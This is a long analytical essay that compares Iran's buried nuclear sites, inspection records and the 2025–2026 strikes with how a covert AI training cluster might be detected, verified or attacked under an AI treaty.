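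CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* relies mainly on radar, which works at night and through cloud. Undisturbed desert looks dark on radar, while walls and graded roads look bright. CSIS found heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024 and a quieter period until January 2026. Since then, every road on the site has become brighter and the area of bare soil has shrunk. Sharper photographs from July 2026 show new concrete on the roads and smaller piles of excavated rock. CSIS infers that Iran has moved from digging to building inside the halls. It saw no extra internal security and only construction vehicles, so it doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet.

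In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post quoted the Institute's analysts as saying that smaller and closed-roof vehicles had been near the entrances for two months, possibly because Iran was fitting out the interior. Both CSIS and the Institute nevertheless consider the site unfinished. They also disagreed about the pace of work in autumn 2025, when Rodgers of CSIS wrote that Iran had stepped up work since the June strikes, while Albright and colleagues at the Institute saw no acceleration. CSIS's own radar series later showed that those months were part of the quieter period, with some exceptions, which mostly supports the Institute's view.

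Movement in and out has been harder to interpret. Iran International's *Possible new defensive activity noted at Iran's Pickaxe complex* (2026) reports that in April Iran partly blocked the two eastern entrances with enough earth to slow any vehicle. Traffic to the western entrances continued in late June, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?*.

*Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that Israeli intelligence concluded that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain after the war of June 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this from images. Looking for power use or heat doesn't help either, because stored centrifuges need no electricity.

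Iran's statements about the site are consistent with several uses. In 2020 it announced an assembly plant. Norman and colleagues say that in 2021 Iran told the IAEA it intended to carry out nuclear activities there, and that the agency has received no other information about the site's purpose. In July 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that no nuclear activity was under way, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump ijesztőt nyilatkozott az iráni háború kapcsán* (2026). All three statements could be true if Iran plans to assemble centrifuges there and has not brought in uranium.

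### One shaft and some power lines

The best evidence about what the halls could support comes from their ventilation and power supply. In July 2024 the Institute published images of a probable ventilation shaft near the eastern entrances, with a road leading up to it and overhead power lines that became buried cables as they approached, Noon Post reports. The Institute thought this equipment suited underground industrial halls but could not confirm what it was for. In February 2026 the Institute wrote that it "seems doubtful" that one probable shaft and these power lines could support enrichment.

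Fordow had two ventilation shafts as well as a building of transformers and chillers, which gives some support to the doubt that Pickaxe Mountain could hold a similar plant. But heat alone is not a strong reason for that doubt. Fordow's centrifuges gave off at most 600 kW, which air flowing through a single shaft a little over two metres wide could carry away. Ventilation also has to give workers fresh air, clear any leaks and help keep the temperature steady, and those needs may be the real constraint.

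A small plant that started from Iran's 60 per cent uranium would need the services even less, because a single cascade could finish the enrichment. CSIS lists such enrichment as one of three likely explanations for the site, along with centrifuge assembly and weapons-related work such as uranium metallurgy. The Institute's observation is therefore evidence against a hall with thousands of running centrifuges but hardly rules out a single cascade.

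Some of the services may also be hidden. The mountain contains a separate, smaller tunnel complex from 2007, whose purpose Iran has never explained. Albright and colleagues say that new alcoves at one of its entrances could house utilities, among other uses. Builders often install cooling equipment late, as they did at the Ajman data centre. The absence of cooling equipment is therefore decent evidence that a site isn't running at full scale today, but poor evidence of what the owner intends.

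### A cluster on the same services

The shaft and power lines would restrict an AI cluster much more than a centrifuge plant. The calculation below is only an illustration, using assumed shaft widths, air speed and line voltage. There is no suggestion that Iran keeps AI chips in Pickaxe Mountain.

Suppose that fans push air up the shaft at 10 metres a second and that the air warms by 15 degrees in the halls. Each cubic metre then carries off about 18 kilojoules:

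Heat removed = π × (width ÷ 2)² × 10 m/s × 18 kJ/m³

A shaft three metres wide would remove about 1,270 kW of heat, enough to cool 700 H100s at 1,800 watts per chip. The power line in the last row is a common type of local line, at 20 kilovolts and 300 amps.

| Assumed service | Limit | H100s | Centrifuges at 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft 2 m wide | 0.57 MW | 310 | 2,800 |
| Shaft 3 m wide | 1.3 MW | 700 | 6,400 |
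| Shaft 5 m wide | 3.5 MW | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| One local power line | 10 MW | 5,600 | 50,000 |

The shaft figures are for air at sea level. At Natanz's altitude the air is about 15 per cent thinner, so the true limits would be lower.

The three-metre shaft could air-cool 700 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about six weeks. They would need 56 years to complete the illustrative frontier run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Cooling 100,000 H100s by air alone would require about 140 such shafts.

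With water cooling, a pair of buried pipes, each 30 centimetres across, could remove about 6 MW of heat if the water moved at two metres a second and warmed by 10 degrees. An analyst who suspected a cluster should therefore spend more time looking for chillers or cooling towers on the surface, including at neighbouring sites, than measuring the shaft.

### False alarms and missed plants

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground project in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Thousands of workers were digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Officials suspected the site would house a secret reactor for making plutonium or a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its work at Yongbyon.

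North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks it admitted an American team in May 1999, and the team found unfinished and nearly empty tunnels. The State Department concluded from their size and layout that the tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and not well designed for separating plutonium. On a second visit a year later, the Americans found nothing to change that conclusion.

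The suspicion of a reactor was wrong, but after the inspection the State Department still could not rule out that North Korea had meant the tunnels for some other nuclear use. In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2026) name Kumchang-ri as the reported location of an outdoor site for testing explosives for nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether that site has any connection with the tunnels.

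The analysts had good evidence of how much North Korea was digging but much less of why. A working reactor gives off a great deal of heat, so checking for cooling equipment would eventually have shown whether the site was a reactor or a bunker. The site was unfinished, though, so there was no cooling equipment to find.

Intelligence services made the opposite error at Fordow, where they watched the tunnels for years before they were sure the site was an enrichment plant. They would have caught Fordow sooner if they had treated every guarded tunnel in Iran as a possible enrichment plant, but they would also have raised many more false alarms like the one at Kumchang-ri.

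A calculation with invented numbers shows why a single clue is seldom enough. Suppose that one guarded tunnel in fifty holds an enrichment plant. Suppose also that air-defence batteries protect 80 per cent of the tunnels with a plant and 10 per cent of the others. The chance that a tunnel with a battery holds a plant is then:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 14 per cent

A second, equally strong clue raises the chance to 57 per cent if it is independent of the first. A security fence is probably not independent of a battery. The army may give both to anything it values, in which case seeing the second adds little. A new power line or a row of chillers is stronger evidence, because missile stores need less power and cooling.

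The evidence on Behjatabad still amounts to one or two weak clues. The first signs of work appeared in December 2025, followed by a road towards the tunnels in January and a second tunnel in June. The Institute finds the speed unusual. In *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that the location and entrances resemble those of Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to be sure. The site lies exactly between two nuclear sites, but there is no engineering reason to put a nuclear plant at the midpoint. Until power lines or cooling equipment point to something else, a missile base is the better guess, because Iran has many of them.

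### The claim about Beijing Military City

Webster makes a similar suggestion about AI in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. The complex covers about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that its military purpose would explain heavy security, that it has room for a giant data centre, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

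He reports finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, though he describes his search as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds, correctly, that a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence, but we would also expect to find none if the complex held no AI chips.

Webster's comparison of Beijing Military City with the campus Meta plans in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is misleading. Webster calls the military complex far bigger than the 92-acre campus, but 92 acres is about four million square feet, the floor area Meta announced for its buildings. The land around them covers some 2,250 acres, so the whole Meta site is larger than Beijing Military City.

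Analysts could use thermal satellites to check whether the lake is unusually warm. A lake sheds roughly 35 more watts per square metre for each degree that its surface warms above normal. If a cluster released 100 MW into a lake of one square kilometre, the surface would warm by about three degrees, and a gigawatt would warm it far more. Analysts could also look for substations in ordinary satellite images. So far, the claim establishes only that the complex has space and a cover story, as many military bases do.

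### What inspectors could confirm inside

Inspectors who get into a suspected enrichment plant can find traces of uranium long after the machines are gone. Plants that handle uranium hexafluoride leak minute amounts, which settle on floors, pipes and tools as particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles. The results can show whether uranium was there and how far the operator enriched it.

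Iran has failed several times to defeat sampling. In 2003 it kept the IAEA from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop for months and renovated the building, but the samples still contained highly enriched uranium. In January 2023, samples from Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared production of only 60 per cent. The Institute lists a November 2018 report on the emptying of a warehouse at Turquz Abad in Tehran, and a report from a year later on undeclared natural uranium found there.

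Particle sampling can't reveal a plant that has yet to receive uranium, such as Fordow in 2009, and new centrifuges stored in Pickaxe Mountain would leave no particles. The results also need interpretation. The IAEA eventually traced most of the highly enriched particles found in 2003 to contamination on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

Delay can also weaken the evidence. At Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon, the Institute reported clean-up work in the summer of 2012 and fresh asphalt in 2013. The agency obtained samples only in September 2015. They contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish what had happened there.

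AI chips leave no residue comparable to uranium's. They contain much the same silicon, copper and solder as other electronics, and any material that rubbed off them would not show what they had computed. A delay that might be too short to clean up traces of uranium could therefore be long enough to remove a cluster. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could draw out a dispute over access to an undeclared site for up to 24 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers, so a crew could clear it in that time by removing about 52 a day. The substation and cooling plant would take longer to remove, and satellite images could show the work.

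Inspectors would have to rely on several other kinds of evidence:

- **Chip counts.** If the chips are still there, inspectors can check their serial numbers, as they would at a declared site. If the hall is empty, they can ask where the chips went and count them at the new location.
- **Power records.** Suppose that an owner declares 20,000 H100s, which would use about 125 GWh in 145 days, and the power company's meters show 626 GWh. The missing 501 GWh would be enough for another 80,000. These records are the nearest thing to uranium particles, because the power company keeps copies that the owner can't carry off with the servers. They don't show what the chips were computing.
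- **Building layout.** Coolant pipes and heavy electrical connections for 120 kW racks would show that someone had planned for dense computing, and their number would limit the size of the cluster.
- **Interviews.** Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well precedented, but unsure to work, because accomplices may lie well. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know and how loyal they are.

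Inspectors at Kumchang-ri could settle most of the question from the layout because a reactor needs a large chamber of a particular kind. AI racks fit in almost any dry tunnel with a level floor, so inspectors could rarely use a site's layout to rule out a cluster. Interviews would be least useful at a small cluster with a few carefully chosen staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to inspection and intelligence. That seems right for a site like Pickaxe Mountain, where six years of good images have not shown what is inside.

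The value of all this depends on what inspectors have a right to see. The early-reporting rule that Iran disputes applies to enrichment plants. A hall that only assembles centrifuges contains no nuclear material, so the basic safeguards agreement doesn't cover it in the same way. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires states to declare such halls and lets inspectors visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, but Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. What Iran must report about Pickaxe Mountain therefore depends on what is inside, which the IAEA cannot check.

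The IAEA has asked Iran for information and access, but CSIS says Iran has reportedly never replied. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that satellite images could not show what was happening at the mountain and that IAEA inspectors should go and look. Rodgers points out that Iran was barring those inspectors at the time.

An AI agreement would have to grant inspectors separate rights of access to serial numbers, electricity records and staff, because permission to walk through a hall would not cover them. Owners would have good reason to object, because an inspector with access to the machines might steal a model or learn about military work. Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information. They suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if a state refused to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement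 could make the refusal itself a breach. These rules would deter stalling, but refusal would still not be good evidence of a hidden cluster. North Korea, for example, spent months resisting inspection of tunnels that turned out to be almost empty.

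## What depth is worth once a site is known

Fordow became public in September 2009, and nobody bombed it until June 2025. Natanz, whose halls are only about eight metres down, became public in August 2002, and nobody bombed it until June 2025 either. Depth made Fordow harder to attack, but since the shallower plant went unbombed for longer, politics must account for much of the delay at both.

### Fordow as a known target

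At a press conference transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025), General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the preparations for the attack on Fordow. An officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specialises in deeply buried targets, began studying the site in 2009, and he and a colleague followed it for more than 15 years. They examined the geology, the excavated rock, the ventilation shafts, the electrical systems and the equipment going in. They realised that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant, and worked with industry to develop one, the 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which only the B-2 bomber drops.

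Depth therefore gave Iran time and reduced the number of countries that could attack the hall directly. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, but Fordow suffered little or no damage in the first week. An Iranian official reported limited damage to some areas, while the IAEA said on 20 June that it knew of none. The United States bombed Fordow on 22 June.

Fordow made over 166 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 60 per cent in the roughly three months covered by the IAEA's last report before the attacks, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. That contains about 112 kg of uranium, enough for nearly three bombs after further enrichment, by the IAEA's rough yardstick of 42 kg per bomb. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* puts the figure at about four bombs, apparently because it counts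 the compound's whole weight as uranium.

A tunnel complex can't be moved, so once the Americans knew where Fordow was, they could study it despite its depth, develop a weapon with that target in mind, and test the weapon on realistic copies. Depth also didn't protect the plant from diplomacy. The 2015 nuclear agreement barred enrichment there for 15 years, and Iran complied for several of them, so the agreement stopped enrichment at Fordow at a time when no available bomb could have.

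### The attacks of June 2025

Israel's first strikes on Natanz destroyed the substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators. On 16 June, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that there was no sign of an attack on the underground hall, but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges. In an interview reported in the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025), he said the sudden power cut had "in great probability" severely damaged or destroyed them.

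The BBC explains that a power cut can send a finely balanced centrifuge rotor out of control, so that parts smash into each other and damage a whole cascade. In a planned shutdown, operators can remove the gas and slow the rotors carefully. They may have no chance to do either if the main and backup power fail together.

Four days later, Grossi (2025) said in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that ground-penetrating weapons appeared to have struck the main hall on 13 June as well. The United States then dropped two GBU-57s on it. About 13,500 centrifuges had been running there, and nobody has established how many failed when the power went out and how many broke in the explosions. Grossi's first judgement was a reasonable engineering inference, but Natanz is not a clean test of what a power cut alone does.

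At Fordow the Americans aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered them with concrete a few days earlier, which suggests it knew they were a weak point. According to Caine, the first bomb at each shaft broke the cap, and the next four went down the opening at more than 300 metres a second. A sixth was a backup in case an earlier one failed. He said most of the damage came from blast and pressure travelling through the open tunnels.

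The GBU-57 is usually said to penetrate about 60 metres of earth, less than the reported depth of Fordow's halls, so the shafts probably mattered a great deal. A US official gave the Associated Press the same total of 12 bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. At Isfahan the United States used cruise missiles, which seem to have hit entrances to the tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium.

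### Months or years

An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only months. Martinez and Boccia (2025), in *Hegseth calls Trump-directed Iran strikes 'resounding success,' intel leak political*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted the setback was years. Hegseth objected that the agency had written its report a day and a half after the attack, with low confidence, and had still considered severe damage likely. He also quoted the CIA's director, who said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Caine gave no damage assessment of his own, because the armed forces leave that to the intelligence agencies. Lopez (2025), writing for the Pentagon's news service in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*, was less careful and said that the operation had destroyed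 Iran's nuclear capabilities.

Just after the American strikes, Grossi said that nobody could yet assess the underground damage at Fordow. He expected it to be very significant, given the size of the explosions and how sensitive centrifuges are to vibration. Five months later, Albright and colleagues judged that the plants at Fordow and Natanz were largely destroyed and that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way. When they laid a picture of the bomb damage at Natanz over an old image of the halls under construction, the hole was directly above the hall that held the cascades.

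Some of these estimates measure different things. Even with a hall in ruins, Iran could still be close to a bomb, because one surviving cascade could finish enriching its 60 per cent uranium. So the bombs could have wrecked Fordow and Hegseth could still have overstated the setback. The evidence for heavy damage at both plants is good, but all of it comes from outside the halls. Any specific estimate of the delay, in months or years, has much weaker support because it depends on stocks of uranium and spare centrifuges that nobody has been able to count.

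### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reports a ceasefire in April, a memorandum in June that Pakistan helped negotiate, and then renewed American attacks in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in mid-November.

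The IAEA confirms that nuclear facilities were among the targets in 2026. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any facility damaged in either year, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). This finding depends on satellite images, which can't show work inside a tunnel. Washington has repeatedly claimed to have destroyed Iran's nuclear sites, but Infobae notes that it has offered no conclusive proof.

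| Site | Well established | Claimed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Loss of the power equipment; strong signs of direct hits on the underground hall | How many centrifuges Iran could repair |
| Fordow | Bomb holes at both ventilation shafts; blocked tunnel entrances in November 2025 | Condition of the hall; how much uranium is inside |
| Isfahan tunnels | Damage to the entrances in June 2025 | Damage inside; state of the new enrichment plant |
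| Pickaxe Mountain | No direct strike by November 2026 | Whether Iran moved centrifuges there |

Iran's highly enriched uranium probably survived the strikes. In March 2026 the IAEA estimated that a little over 200 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still at Isfahan and that some was also at Natanz. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security of 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan, with perhaps 80 kg at Fordow. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach those at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

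Depth seems to have protected stored goods better than working machines. A cylinder of uranium needs no electricity or ventilation, so an attacker who can't reach it can only block the way in. A running plant needs cables and openings, and the bombs at Fordow entered through the openings.

The attacks have also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted. The IAEA has never inspected the new plant at Isfahan and is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

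### Weapons for Pickaxe Mountain

The Indian Express reports that the halls at Pickaxe Mountain are an estimated 80 to 100 metres below the surface, under hard granite. This range overlaps with the depth reported in the press for Fordow, so the new site may not be much deeper. The granite also adds protection, because a bomb penetrates less deeply into hard rock than into earth.

Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon innovation agency has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57. Trevithick (2026), in *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*, connects work at a New Mexico test range with a possible attack on Pickaxe Mountain. The range was also used to prepare for the 2025 strikes. The work there is evidence that the Pentagon takes the target seriously, but it doesn't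 show that a new weapon would succeed or that anyone has decided to use it.

President Trump sounds more confident, saying in October 2026 that the United States could "knock it out fast" and would not need a nuclear weapon, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat*. He might be right about a working enrichment plant, since the probable ventilation shaft and the power lines would be obvious targets. If the mountain holds only crated centrifuges, as Israeli intelligence suspects, cutting the power would achieve nothing. Collapsing the entrances would delay use of the centrifuges until Iran dug them out.

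### Moving the chillers at Natanz

In late August and early September 2025, Iran moved at least 19 of Natanz's chillers to different parts of the complex. Albright and colleagues think it wanted to protect valuable, hard-to-replace equipment from another attack. They also saw signs that Iran was trying to protect the site's remaining utilities.

Iran could scatter its chillers because the halls were idle. A working chiller has to stay connected to the hall it cools, with open air around it, so an owner cannot scatter chillers while using them. The move suggests Iran regarded its surface equipment as vulnerable even after losing what was underground. It is weaker evidence that destroying the chillers would have stopped enrichment, because enough of them survived the June strikes to be worth saving, and at Natanz Israel had targeted the electrical equipment.

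### A buried cluster after an attack on the surface

An enrichment hall can run for a while without its outside cooling equipment. Suppose that Fordow had a tank of 1,000 cubic metres of cold water inside the mountain and that an attacker destroyed all the cooling equipment outside. While warming by 10 degrees, the water could absorb the heat of the centrifuges, at their highest estimated power, for about 19 hours. The same tank could absorb the 132 MW of heat from a hall full of dense AI racks for about five minutes.

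The amount of stored fuel needed differs in a similar way. At the diesel consumption assumed earlier, supplying 600 kW for 30 days takes about 108,000 litres, which four tanker lorries could deliver and an owner could store underground. The full cluster, at 158 MW with cooling, would need 28 million litres for the same period, or about 950 lorry loads. In both cases the generators would also need air and an outlet for their exhaust.

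However deep the racks were buried, the substation and about 90 chillers would still be in the open, where an attacker could destroy them without a 13-tonne bomb. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. It lists underground construction, air defences and jamming among the available protections, but warns that such measures are costly and may fail against disruption of the power supply or sustained attacks by cheap drones.

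Data centres have already been targets in the war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities. The company confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from water released by its fire-suppression systems. According to the Modern War Institute, the sites were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the attack disrupted banks and payment services. These were ordinary cloud facilities above ground, so the attack is weak evidence of how a buried training cluster would fare. It does show that a fairly cheap weapon can interrupt computing without destroying every server, and that water can damage equipment the explosion missed.

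An owner could prepare by storing spare chillers and transformers elsewhere and building more than one power connection. After a single raid, these might bring the cluster back in weeks. Without spares, it could take much longer, because the largest transformers are built to order and delivery can take more than a year. Spares would help less if the enemy attacked again each time the equipment was replaced. The sixteen months without visible repairs at Iran's plants are a poor guide to how long rebuilding takes, because Iran may see no point in replacing a substation that serves a wrecked hall or would be bombed again.

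### Restarting a training run

A sudden power cut does much less harm to a training run than to a centrifuge cascade. Developers regularly save the model's parameters and the other numbers needed to resume training. They would do this even in peacetime, because chips in a large cluster often fail. If the power goes, the run loses only the work done since the last save. With hourly saves, that is at most an hour out of the 145 days in the earlier example. Once power and cooling return, operators check the equipment, replace what has failed and resume training.

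A saved copy of a trillion-parameter model might take up about 14 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. The owner can send copies to other cities while the run continues, so a strike on the cluster would not erase the work.

| | Enrichment hall | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of power | May wreck many centrifuges | Usually costs the work since the last save |
| Blast inside the hall | Breaks machines that are very sensitive to vibration | Breaks racks, pipes and many chips |
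| Replacing the machines | Iran can make centrifuges, if its workshops survive | Most states must import chips |
| Work already done | Enriched uranium, in one place at a time | Files that can exist in many places |

This comparison assumes that the chips survive. Surface attacks might leave most of them intact, but a blast like the one Caine described at Fordow would not. Unlike centrifuges, server racks have no rotors to fly apart, but overpressure in a tunnel could still tear out coolant pipes and crush servers. No public test shows how many chips would remain usable.

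Losing the chips would hurt even an owner with a perfect copy of the model. Suppose an attacker destroys 100,000 H100s halfway through the run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The remaining half would have taken about 72 days. An owner with 10,000 H100s elsewhere could continue from the saved copy but would need about two years to finish.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

Deterrence by threat of attack depends on finding the rival's computing power. A government might warn that it will cripple any secret attempt to build a decisive AI system, but a rival that believes its cluster is undiscovered has little reason to take the warning seriously. Chips are the best target because they are scarce and physical, whereas researchers can move and algorithms can spread. An attacker that knows where a large cluster is may need little else, since it can disable the surface equipment with ordinary weapons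 rather than spend fifteen years developing a special one.

A government that knew a rival had a secret cluster, but not where, could instead threaten sanctions or an attack on the rival's known data centres. It would still need good evidence that the cluster exists. Attacking known data centres would also put more civilians at risk, as the disruption to banks in the Gulf suggests, so the threat may be harder to believe. Computer sabotage is another option, but the attacker would need a way into the cluster's network, which may be harder to find than its location.

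Once a model is trained, a strike on the main cluster can't take it away from its owner if copies survive elsewhere. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 16 H100s. These fill two servers, draw about 20 kW at most and are just few enough to escape registration under the treaty that MIRI proposes. A strike could still slow further research and limit how widely the owner uses the model, because a handful of chips could not serve millions of users or run a large research programme. But it would come too late if the danger is one specific ability that a few running copies are enough to use.

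Iran's experience also gives little reason to expect deterrence to work, since the threat of attack led it to dig deeper rather than give up enrichment. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said in November 2026 that Iran had built underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The same threat could lead an AI developer to divide its cluster among smaller sites, which would be harder to find, and each strike would destroy less. It could also end inspections at declared data centres, as the attacks on Iran have ended most IAEA inspections there, and so cut off access to chip records that might reveal a hidden cluster.

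An attacker would also have much less time than the United States had at Fordow. If analysts took as long to identify a cluster as they took to identify Fordow, the owner could finish the 145-day run and copy the model before anyone was ready to strike.
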